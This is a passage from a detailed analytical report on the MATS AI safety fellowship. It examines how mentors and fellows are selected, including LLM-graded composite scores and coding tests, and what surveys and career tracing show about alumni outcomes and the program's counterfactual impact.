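| Other companies and funders | 5 | Coefficient Giving, Juniper Ventures, Lila Sciences, Metaculus, SynX Therapeutics |
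| Unidentified | 32 | |

More than half the streams are unidentified, so every figure is a minimum. The university count is too low because the unidentified mentors include academics such as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.

Counting streams also understates how many mentors come from frontier labs. Anthropic's one stream has 11 mentors, so at least 13 mentors work at frontier labs. OpenAI has no stream under its own name on the list, but MATS says OpenAI researchers will mentor that cohort. In summer 2026, Anthropic's mentors were part of a larger "megastream". According to MATS, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects to its fellows at a session that Anthropic ran.

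A mentor's employer only roughly indicates their research agenda, because researchers move between organizations. Among Anthropic's 11 mentors, Fabien Roger came from Redwood Research, Stephen McAleer from OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini from Google DeepMind. A fellow at a nonprofit may therefore work on much the same questions as one at a company.

### A broad portfolio or an established consensus

MATS describes its choice of mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets". Nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, so MATS supports many, and it tries to judge each mentor partly by what the others are already doing. Kidd compared MATS to an index fund. The portfolio includes some long shots, such as the work of Simplex and Timaeus on the theory behind interpretability. Kidd also thinks the field's central ideas are still its best bets, and advised against moving strong experimental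 researchers off them to look for new ones.

A critic could argue that this process tends to favor people with an established research agenda, even if every advisor is fair. The advisors are well-known researchers, many of them mentors themselves. They score applicants on work they mostly know well, and MATS selects those with the highest average scores.

In winter 2024-25, half of the advisors worked on interpretability, yet interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate. This is evidence against the simplest form of this criticism, that advisors reward their own fields. However, half also worked on control or red-teaming, and oversight and control applicants had the highest acceptance rate. MATS had already decided to reduce interpretability's share, so its policy may explain the difference better than the advisors' preferences do.

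Theoretical work still received places. Agency made up 17% of applicants and 13% of fellows, a modest drop for an area where few advisors worked. Governance fell further, from 17% to 10%. Lower scores could reflect weaker proposals, a panel that undervalued the subject, or both.

The shares by area are also too coarse to test the criticism properly. Eleven mentors in oversight and control could be pursuing eleven different ideas or variations on one. A better test would compare applicants with the same average score to see whether those the advisors disagreed about were less likely to get in, and whether their proposals were more unusual. MATS collected the individual scores this would require but has published only totals and averages.

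## What MATS application records show about who is admitted

Much more detail is available about how MATS chooses fellows than about how it chooses mentors. The unsigned analysis *MATS fellow selection*, dated May 10, 2026, uses anonymized records from five cohorts. Its purpose was to help MATS redesign its selection process for autumn 2026. Its 31 short reports are each labeled with a letter and a number.

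The analysis is exploratory. The author ran many tests without a general correction for multiple comparisons, so some patterns probably arose by chance. Some written summaries also disagree with the tables beside them. For example, the text of MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree, but in the table that share falls from 44% to 35%. The tables are probably more reliable because they come more directly from the records.

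### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

In summer 2026, MATS reviewed all applications centrally for the first time. Before that, streams reviewed their own applicants, with some central review in the previous cohort.

The new process had three stages. First, a language model rejected applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applicants against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a composite score. Applicants who passed this stage could apply to streams, and each stream ranked the people it wanted. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers:

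| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first AI screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| At least one stream showed interest, such as by inviting them to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Streams ranked 63 people who received no offer, and these people went on a waiting list. MATS had become much harder to get into since summer 2023, when it accepted 13% of applicants.

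The composite score removed more people than the streams did. About 1,190 applicants passed the first screen but never reached a stream, while the streams turned down 615. The criteria behind the score therefore had a large effect on who could enter the field through MATS.

The Empirical track had 1,683 applicants and made offers to 6% of them. Policy and Strategy had 445 applicants and made offers to 4%. People could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

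It is unclear exactly how many people reached the streams. The text puts the cut at about the top 600, the table has 804, and other reports in the analysis give 1,059 people who applied to at least one stream. Some entered by other routes, including a high score on a coding test, so figures for people who passed the cut differ slightly between reports.

The language model also advised each stream on which applicants to advance. According to MATS's *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, it had recommended advancing the applicant in 251 of the 257 cases where a stream later ranked someone. It recommended advancing the applicant in 91% of all cases, so much of that agreement would be expected by chance. The advice still had some value, since streams ranked 5.9% of the applicants it strongly recommended, 2.1% of those it recommended less strongly, and under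 1% of those it advised them to reject. However, streams could see the advice, so it may have influenced their rankings.

### How the composite score works

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives the formula for the Empirical track:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The composite runs from 0 to 4. Technical execution is itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and math (20%). MATS also multiplies the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's past work is directly relevant to the streams they applied to, 0.85 if adjacent, and 0.60 if distant.

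A hypothetical applicant might score 4 for research skills, 3 for soft skills and 3.1 for technical execution. The technical execution score combines 3 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering and 2 for math.

| Past work | Calculation | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × (4 × 1.00) + 0.35 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3 | 3.54 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × (4 × 0.85) + 0.35 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3 | 3.24 |
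| Distant | 0.50 × (4 × 0.60) + 0.35 × 3.1 + 0.15 × 3 | 2.74 |

The applicant is equally skilled in all three cases, but loses 0.80 points if their past work is distant from the streams' topics. That is more than the gap between applicants who advanced and most of those who didn't. In MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, Empirical applicants who reached the streams had an average composite of 2.46, while most of those who missed the cut averaged 1.78, a difference of 0.68. The invented applicant would probably still advance, but someone with 4 for research skills and 2 for everything else would drop from 3.00 to 2.20 and might not get through.

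There is a reasonable case for the discount, since the program is short and people with related experience can start sooner. But it also favors people who have already worked on mentors' topics, so an outsider needs stronger skills to get the same score. Because relevance depends on the streams, fewer applicants would count as distant if the program had a wider range of mentors.

MATS set the weights by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* tested whether other weights would have predicted the streams' choices better. It used AUC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful applicant above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Weights fitted to the data raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.71, which could easily be chance in a sample of 480. The fitted weights were higher for math and zero for machine-learning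 engineering.

The author also tried other relevance multipliers, found that none raised the AUC by more than 0.01, and concluded that the existing ones were close to optimal. This conclusion is too strong. Everyone in the sample had already reached the streams, mostly by passing a cut that used those multipliers. Success meant that a stream ranked the applicant, so the test can show that the discount fits mentors' preferences but not that people from distant fields do worse research. The author tried no multiplier above 0.70 for distant work, and so never tested removing the discount.

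The composite as a whole had an AUC of 0.82 among all Empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the streams. The lower figure is the fairer test, because the cut eliminated most low scorers before any stream could choose them.

The author recommends rejecting everyone below roughly the 30th to 40th percentile of the applicants who now reach the streams, because streams almost never rank them. The table in MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts that reason. Streams ranked 19% of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7% in the second, 30% in the third and 2% in the fourth. These four groups contained 33 of the table's 130 ranked applicants, so a cutoff at the 40th percentile could have removed a quarter of the applicants streams wanted. Some of the 33 may have come in by other routes, which MATS could keep open.

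According to MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, the policy and governance tracks use a different formula, which replaces technical execution with analytical communication and considers both policy relevance and technical relevance. The formula predicted streams' choices moderately well, with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.75 for the two tracks. Streams ranked none of the 91 applicants who scored low on research skills.

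### Which applicants the streams ranked

Three other characteristics went with a better chance:

| Characteristic | Groups compared | Share that streams ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | Lowest fifth / highest fifth | 3.8% / 15.1% |
| Referee from an AI safety organization | No / yes | 7.2% / 19.6% |
| Earlier application to MATS | No / yes | 6.2% / 15.2% |

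MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order of priority and scored how closely each answer matched its reference order. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the share of applicants that streams ranked rose steadily with this score. The score predicted ranking with an AUC of 0.65 overall and 0.61 among Empirical applicants who reached the streams. The number of kinds of AI safety experience that applicants listed was a weaker predictor, with an AUC of 0.53.

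The score can't show whether an applicant who agrees with MATS's reference order understands the arguments well or has only picked up the field's usual opinions. Outsiders also can't judge how debatable the order is, because the analysis doesn't include it. Whatever the reason for agreement, the people MATS admits probably agree with the order more than the average applicant does, so fellows' priorities are probably somewhat alike before the program starts.

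The referee comparison comes from MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*. It somewhat overstates the difference, because 412 applicants had no referee that MATS could categorize, and streams ranked only three of them. Many had probably dropped out before MATS collected references. Excluding all 412, the gap is still large, at 19.6% against 8.9%. Applicants with a referee in academic AI research had a smaller advantage, 11.3% against 7.1%. The author describes government referees as a negative sign, but the table shows 12.2% against 8.3% in their favor.

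Reviewers saw the references, and a mentor may trust a recommendation from someone they know. But people with a referee at an AI safety organization have often worked with one, so they may simply have more relevant experience. In the previous cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with such a referee 7.65 out of 10 on average and the 54 without one 7.31, according to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Once reviewers' scores were taken into account, knowing about the referee did not help predict mentors' ratings.

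Returning applicants kept their advantage after the composite cut. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 25.9% of the returning Empirical applicants who reached them and 14.6% of the first-timers, although the two groups' average composites were almost the same, at 2.51 and 2.44. The author concludes that the gap narrows at this stage, which is true of the ratio, but the difference grows from 9 to 11 percentage points. The streams apparently valued something in returning applicants that the composite didn't capture. Those applicants may have done more research since their last attempt, chosen better-suited streams or got to know mentors. The stronger rejected applicants may also have been more likely to try again.

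None of these comparisons shows what caused applicants to be admitted. An applicant who found a referee at an AI safety organization without gaining any new experience might do no better than before. To find out, MATS could hide referees' employers from reviewers for a random half of applicants and compare the results. The form asked returning applicants only whether they had applied before, but MATS could at least match them to their earlier applications and see what had changed.

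People who applied to more streams also did better, up to a point. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that streams ranked 5.5% of people who applied to one or two streams and 29.5% of those who applied to 16 to 20. The author attributes most of this to stronger applicants applying more widely. But in a model that included both factors, the number of streams had a larger coefficient (0.28) than the composite (0.19). Applying widely may itself help, perhaps because each additional mentor is another chance of a good match.

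Applicants who appeared to have used AI for their writing did worse. MATS checked applications with a program that detects AI-written text, and its *B7 — Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the program flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants checked. Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose explanation of their risk priorities was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation appeared to be human-written. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with people who use AI to edit text in a second language, and the flagged applicants also had slightly lower composite scores.

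Each of these signals is weak, but they are more informative together. MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five scores were above the median for each Empirical applicant who reached the streams. The five were the composite, the coding test, agreement on risks, the number of kinds of AI safety experience, and a test of research taste (AUC 0.63 on its own). Streams ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none of the scores and 67% of those above it on all five, though the last group had only 24 people.

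### The coding test

For several cohorts, MATS used a standardized coding test from the company CodeSignal. The author compared the scores with two outcomes, which were whether applicants got in and how highly mentors rated them during the program. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives results for the three cohorts before summer 2026, which MATS numbers 7.0 to 9.0:

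| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows in the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

MATS applicants' test scores predicted admission fairly well, partly because reviewers could use the scores when deciding whom to admit. Among admitted fellows, those with higher scores did not receive better ratings.

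The author calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. But mentors rate only the people who got in, which can hide a real relationship between coding ability and ratings, so the result doesn't show that coding ability is unimportant.

As a simplified example, suppose applicants score 1, 2 or 3 for both coding and research judgment, with all nine combinations equally common, and a fellow's later performance is exactly the sum of the two scores. Among all applicants, the best coders would average 5 for performance and the worst would average 3, so coding matters.

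Now suppose the program admits only people with a total of at least 5. Three combinations remain: a coding score of 2 with a judgment score of 3, 3 with 2, and 3 with 3. None of the worst coders get in. The admitted coders who scored 2 all have excellent judgment and perform at 5, while those who scored 3 perform at 5.5 on average. The difference has shrunk from 2 points to half a point, which would be easy to miss with 60 or 70 fellows and imprecise ratings.

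The more detailed results provide some weak evidence of this. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, including alignment with the program's mission. The mission alignment ratings correlated negatively with coding scores in all three cohorts (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). That would make sense if some weaker coders got in because they were especially motivated to work on AI safety. It could also be chance, or strong coders could be less interested in safety on average.

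In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave applicants to their joint stream a five-hour research-engineering test. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the composite and 87 people's scores on this test. The author warns that the correlation among applicants in general would probably be higher, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, a caution that also applies to the coding test.

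MATS used a different coding test in summer 2026. According to MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the test had an AUC of 0.61 for predicting which Empirical applicants the streams would rank after the cut. Adding the test to the composite improved the prediction very little.

MATS also advanced 14 applicants to the streams because they scored in the top tenth on the coding test, and streams ranked five of them. The author compares them with the 14 lowest scorers who passed the cut normally, none of whom a stream ranked. But those lowest scorers had an average composite of 0.06, so some of their scores were probably missing rather than low. The applicants who advanced for their coding averaged 2.55, higher than the average for everyone who reached the streams. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think the coding route found good people whom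 the composite had undervalued.

### How well applications predict mentors' ratings

Applications predicted mentors' ratings poorly, even with all the available information. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education, skill levels and, where available, reviewers' scores. These explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The author summarizes this as under 25%, but the figures for 8.0 and 9.0 are higher.

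The true figures could be lower still. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows, and the author didn't check the results on new people. With so few fellows, even random numbers would appear to explain some of the variation. If the models used five measures in the first cohort and nine in the later ones, as the description suggests, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% on average, so the result for cohort 7.0 is no better than chance.

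But selection hides some of the value of applications here too. Applications might be a good way to identify people who would struggle, but if MATS rejects those people, mentors never rate them. The author similarly concludes that applications may help rule out weak candidates but can't reliably rank the strong ones.

MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that reviewers' scores for an applicant's publication record were the most consistent signal, helping predict both mentors' ratings and later publications. Relying on these scores may favor people who have already had good research opportunities.

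In the summer of 2026, MATS had language models grade applications. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* makes a partial comparison using older applications. Human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variation in ratings in two cohorts, while counts of the skills that a language model found in résumés explained 5% and 6%. The author notes that these counts are only a simple part of the new method, so the full version could do better. The 2026 cohort was only starting at the time of the analysis, so it is too early to know whether the new method selects better fellows.

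The ratings themselves are also a problem, because their four scores overlap. Mentors score fellows separately on knowledge of the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the best single scale, to which all four scores contributed about equally, captured 60% to 69% of the differences between fellows. If the scores had been unrelated, it would have captured only about 25%.

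Mentors therefore seem to form one general impression of a fellow. Fellows who are good at one thing may also be good at the others, or a mentor who likes a fellow may rate them higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. If there is a halo effect, a fellow who shares the mentor's priorities might also get a higher score for research skill. The data can't separate these explanations. A second scale captured another 21% to 23%, so the general impression doesn't fully explain the ratings.

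Reviewers who grade fellows' research plans often disagreed with mentors. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that the correlation between those grades and mentors' ratings was 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. The grades also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. Writing a good research plan and impressing one's mentor may be quite different achievements, or both measures may be imprecise.

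MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. It suggests that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does. But mentors may also expect more as fellows improve, which would keep the ratings flat even if selection were getting better.

### What different streams look for

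MATS compared what interpretability, capability-evaluation and control streams valued in applicants in summer 2026. In the table below, a positive number means streams were more likely to rank applicants who scored higher on that attribute, if their other scores were equal, and a negative number means they were less likely to.

| Attribute | Interpretability | Capability evaluation | Control and oversight |
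|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills, adjusted for relevance | +0.81 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.31 | +0.23 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| Math | +1.16 | −0.11 | +0.15 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | −0.43 | +0.46 |

Interpretability streams strongly favored math and relevant research skills. An applicant whose math score was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation) had about three times the odds of being on an interpretability stream's list. Control and oversight streams put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. The author describes control and oversight streams as strongly negative about math, but the table shows a small positive number.

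The pattern for capability evaluation is less clear. People who do well on one attribute often do well on others, which makes separate effects hard to estimate, so the negative number for soft skills doesn't necessarily mean that these mentors prefer people who communicate badly. Each group of streams ranked only 41 to 60 applicants, about half of the applicants lacked at least one score, and the author gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

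Math is important to interpretability streams, but it counts for only 7% of the composite score. Raising a math score from 2 to 4 adds 0.14 points to the composite, while the same improvement in machine-learning engineering adds 0.35. A mathematician with little engineering experience could miss the cut before any interpretability mentor saw the application. The author suggests giving streams an additional score suited to their subject, but this wouldn't help applicants who had already missed the cut.

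Individual streams also differed in how closely their rankings followed the composite. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that ranked at least five people. The correlation between a stream's ranking and the composite ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, with a median of 0.20. All but one of these streams ranked 13 people or fewer, so much of the spread could be chance. Still, the low median and the differences between subjects suggest that mentors don't all want the same kind of person. Any uniformity in who is selected probably comes more from the central stages, which apply the same formula to every applicant to a track.

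Most fellows joined one of their top three streams. MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* covers 108 people who accepted an offer. Of these, 66 (61%) joined a top-three choice, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another summary in the analysis gives 73%, apparently because it leaves out 18 people whose stream was not on their list.

The joint Anthropic and OpenAI stream relied heavily on its own test. Its staff reviewed about 600 applicants and invited roughly 80 to 110 to take it. The six applicants who received offers averaged 31.8 on the test, compared with 22.2 for the 80 who were rejected after taking it. Their composite scores were only slightly higher, at 2.87 against 2.72. Mentors in other streams were still interested in some of those 80 and ranked 29% of them. Anthropic also considered some MATS applicants for its own fellowship, so applying to MATS could lead to a place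 at the company instead.

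## Where participants go, according to surveys and career tracing

MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety. It is less clear how many of them work at AI companies, and nobody has measured how many would have entered the field without the program.

### How many alumni stay in the field

When it announced its summer 2026 program, MATS said that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded startups in the field that were still active. Leaving out recent graduates makes sense, since some are still looking for work or finishing an extension. But in another call for the same cohort, MATS gave the figure for alumni in general, and Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. Kidd then explained that the 80% included independent researchers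 who live on grants, so not all of these jobs are permanent.

An earlier survey is easier to check because its response rate is public. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024 and received 72 replies. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs by the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters, gives the response rate as 46%, so MATS asked about 157 people. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or about 56 people.

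The true share among all 157 depends on what the 85 people who didn't reply were doing:

| Share of non-respondents in the field | Alumni in the field | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 36% |
| 39% (half the rate among respondents) | 89 | 57% |
| 78% (the same rate as respondents) | 122 | 78% |
| All | 141 | 90% |

The true share was probably somewhat below 78%, because alumni who have found the work they wanted have more reason to answer a survey from the program that trained them. But some people ignore surveys because they are busy with research.

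### Which employers they join

No reliable published figures show how alumni are divided among company safety teams, nonprofits, government and universities. When recruiting for its ninth cohort, MATS said more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". That total combines three AI companies with a government institute and several research organizations.

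The figure of 200 may also include nearly everyone in the 80%. If the 446 fellows include the 77 and 98 in the two cohorts that finished in 2025, about 270 people graduated earlier, and 80% of 270 is about 217. That figure would then show little about how many alumni work at the named organizations.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS's *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?* reports outcomes for the 106 respondents from the summer 2023 cohort onward. The figures in its "frontier lab" column range from 50% to 100% by cohort, but they are very unlikely to be the share of alumni who work at frontier labs. Across all the cohorts, 81% of respondents count under "frontier lab" and 95% under "AI safety org", so at least three quarters must count under both. The written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for safety organizations, although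 no cohort in the table is below 83%.

The clearest split covers only 18 people. MATS ran a four-month extension for 36 fellows in spring and summer 2024, then contacted them about five months later. Half of them replied. Their situations, converted from percentages into numbers of people, were as follows:

| Situation in December 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 |
| PhD | 4 |
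| Job at an established organization | 3 |
| No job | 3 |
| Co-founded a safety organization | 1 |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 |

MATS also gives a lower figure of 6%, or one person, for jobs at technical safety organizations. The table uses the figure of about 17% for established organizations, which makes the rows add up to 18.

Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join a frontier lab, in a technical job unrelated to safety. These findings are the best reason to distrust the "frontier lab" column in the 2025 survey, which shows 100% for the four respondents from the same extension. A problem with the column is more likely than all four having moved to frontier labs in the following months.

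Sixteen fellows answered a separate survey at the end of the extension, and most worried that they lacked enough technical experience. Some mentioned that leading companies ask for three to five years of engineering work. Between 30% and 50% raised problems with visas or location. Five months may also have been too short to judge, since Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interviews at the largest AI companies can take three to six months.

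Ten of the 18 fellows in the follow-up were doing independent research or a PhD, so a fellow can finish the main program and an extension, stay in AI safety, and still not get a job at a company. The follow-up is now two years old and too small to describe alumni in general.

### Fellows who do more than one program

Some people go from one fellowship to another before they find a job. Christopher Clay traced 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Thomas-Walters describes Clay's dataset as the largest of its kind.

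Of MATS participants, 15.1% had done another fellowship beforehand and 6.9% did one afterward. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done one beforehand and 20.2% did one afterward. MATS therefore seems to come later in people's training. The figures for later fellowships are probably too low, because the dataset includes people who were still in a program.

Clay also found 13 people who had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. When someone goes through two programs and then gets a job, both programs can count it as a placement, so adding up their reported placements would overstate how many people they have brought into the field.

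### Whether the programs also supply capabilities work

Capabilities work makes AI models more powerful, whether or not it makes them safer. In a 2023 post about criticisms of programs that try to expand the field, MATS acknowledged a real concern that such programs might encourage people who end up advancing capabilities.

Estimates of how many participants go into capabilities work range from 1.4% to about 10%. The low figure comes from the 2024 survey, in which one respondent was working or interning on capabilities. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the people in the nine fellowships, or around 30, had jobs at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That quick count relied partly on AI tools and partly on Clay's own judgment of who worked in safety. The highest estimate comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by a grantmaker at Coefficient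 Giving. The commenter, writing on behalf of MATS, said that its career data showed eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. If 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio puts about 10% in capabilities.

These estimates are more compatible than they look. The 2024 survey probably missed people who had left the field and saw no reason to reply. Clay's nine fellowships include several in policy and one in journalism, whose alumni are less likely to get technical jobs at AI companies. If all 30 people in Clay's count had attended MATS, they would make up about 14% of the 218 MATS participants in the dataset, so a figure of 10% for MATS is possible.

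A job outside a safety team isn't necessarily capabilities work, since companies also employ people in policy, security and operations. These figures also don't show how many alumni work on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. An alumnus on a pretraining team might affect capabilities much more than one who builds a billing system, but each counts as one non-safety job.

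One defense of the programs is that safety is the smaller field, so each additional person matters more there. Another commenter on the Coefficient Giving post gave a hypothetical example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a program adds 500 people to each group, the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

This argument would also justify a program that sent 900 people into capabilities and 100 into safety, since with the same starting numbers it would improve the ratio slightly, to 9.9 to 1. Such a program would train mostly capabilities researchers, and it might leave less time to solve safety problems before much more powerful systems arrive. A better test is whether the good done by the people who go into safety outweighs the harm done by those who go into capabilities. With eight people going into safety for each one going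 into capabilities, MATS passes unless one capabilities researcher does more harm than eight safety researchers do good. The commenter from MATS thought that one typical new safety researcher could offset about 100 new capabilities researchers, and considered 10 a reasonable estimate too. MATS would easily pass on either number, but both are guesses.

A deeper objection is that some safety research speeds up capabilities. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. When The Cognitive Revolution asked whether safety research advances capabilities unnecessarily, Kidd was undecided about RLHF. Kidd thought that someone else would soon have invented it, and that more capable models have made some safety research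 possible, including most AI control work.

If the objection is right, the 8-to-1 ratio is misleading, because some of the eight also contribute to capabilities. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post argued that this applies especially to methods that make current models reliable but would fail on much more capable ones. Whether a particular method would fail in this way is a technical question that can't be answered by counting jobs.

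A further comment extended the criticism to the whole effort to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks from AI. It argued that this effort helped bring about the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so may have done more harm than good. The grantmaker replied that the same effort also created the field that studies these risks, and that without it people would be less prepared for them. The grantmaker added that capabilities research now attracts so much money from elsewhere that a few more recruits probably make less difference than they once did. This second point is more relevant to today's fellowships, which can't affect whether those companies exist.

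### What people credit for their careers

In the 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21), and individual support from MATS staff (13).

Skill was the most common single answer among alumni, but résumés, connections and references together received more mentions, 75 in total. The written summary's claim that alumni named skills less often than connections and credentials is true only of this combined count. Skills are worth separating from connections and credentials because a program that makes people better researchers adds something to the field, whereas a reference may mainly change which of several good applicants gets a job. References can still save employers time when someone they trust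 has already worked with an applicant.

In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, 12% named conferences run by the effective altruism movement, and only 2% (six people) named MATS.

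That low number is a poor measure of MATS's influence today, because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had trained few people. Coefficient Giving also found some respondents through organizations it funds to recruit and train people, and respondents knew who was asking, so they may have been more likely to name those organizations.

Still, the results suggest many people are already interested in AI safety before they apply to a fellowship. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, joined a reading group on AI safety at Harvard and made most of his close friends there. He met Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, at a retreat, then did MATS at Redwood and stayed on. Kaufman told Coefficient Giving that interning at Redwood, through MATS or in some other way, had been necessary for taking a full-time job there. It is hard to say how much of his career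 to credit to MATS, since the reading group and the retreat came first.

### What would have happened without the programs

The counterfactual effect of a program is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. If 65 of them would have done so anyway, the program added 15 people to the field. If 20 would have, it added 60. The placement rate is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many people the program added. A company's conversion rate, the share of its fellows who later join it, has the same problem.

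Some survey answers suggest that many MATS fellows would have stayed close to the field without the program. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows in the winter 2023-24 cohort what they might have done that winter without MATS. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by a job at a technology company outside alignment (21%), and 13% said they might have done alignment research with a mentor. Fellows could give several answers, so these shares may overlap.

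In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be mistaking the effect of choosing such people for the effect of training them. This concern is reasonable, but being willing to work unpaid for ten weeks doesn't show that someone would have found a mentor or a job without MATS.

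Alumni in the same survey also credited MATS for their research, with 78% saying that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a very small chance. The case is stronger for some individual projects. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, where he had time to develop its research agenda and found some of its first staff.

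Kidd mainly answers this kind of criticism by saying that MATS aims above all to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, including some who would have got there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. In an earlier comment, Kidd described the realistic alternative for a newcomer as getting a grant, moving to a city with many AI safety researchers, and hoping that a mentor answers emails. Even a fellow who would have succeeded that way might have taken much longer.

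Surveys can't establish whether a program changed fellows' careers, because fellows don't know what would have happened without it. A better method would compare fellows with similar people who didn't take part, but none of the 17 programs in the audit by Thomas-Walters, which included MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, had published such a comparison. Only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

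### Comparing fellows with people who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposes that programs compare applicants who barely got in with applicants who barely missed. This method, called regression discontinuity, relies on the two groups being almost equally good, so a sudden difference in their later careers is probably due to the program.

Some evidence suggests that a gap of a few tenths in an application score is a poor guide to who will do better. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, then rated them again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, so many people moved up or down by a point or more.

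To make the comparison, a program would need several things:

- It would need to have kept its application scores and to know where the cutoff was.
- It would have to choose the outcome before looking at the results. Thomas-Walters suggests whether each person works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
- It would have to find that outcome for rejected applicants as well as fellows. Public profiles and conference papers would often be enough, so the study wouldn't depend on who answers a survey.
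- It would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data in this way, since they applied for a place and not to join a study.

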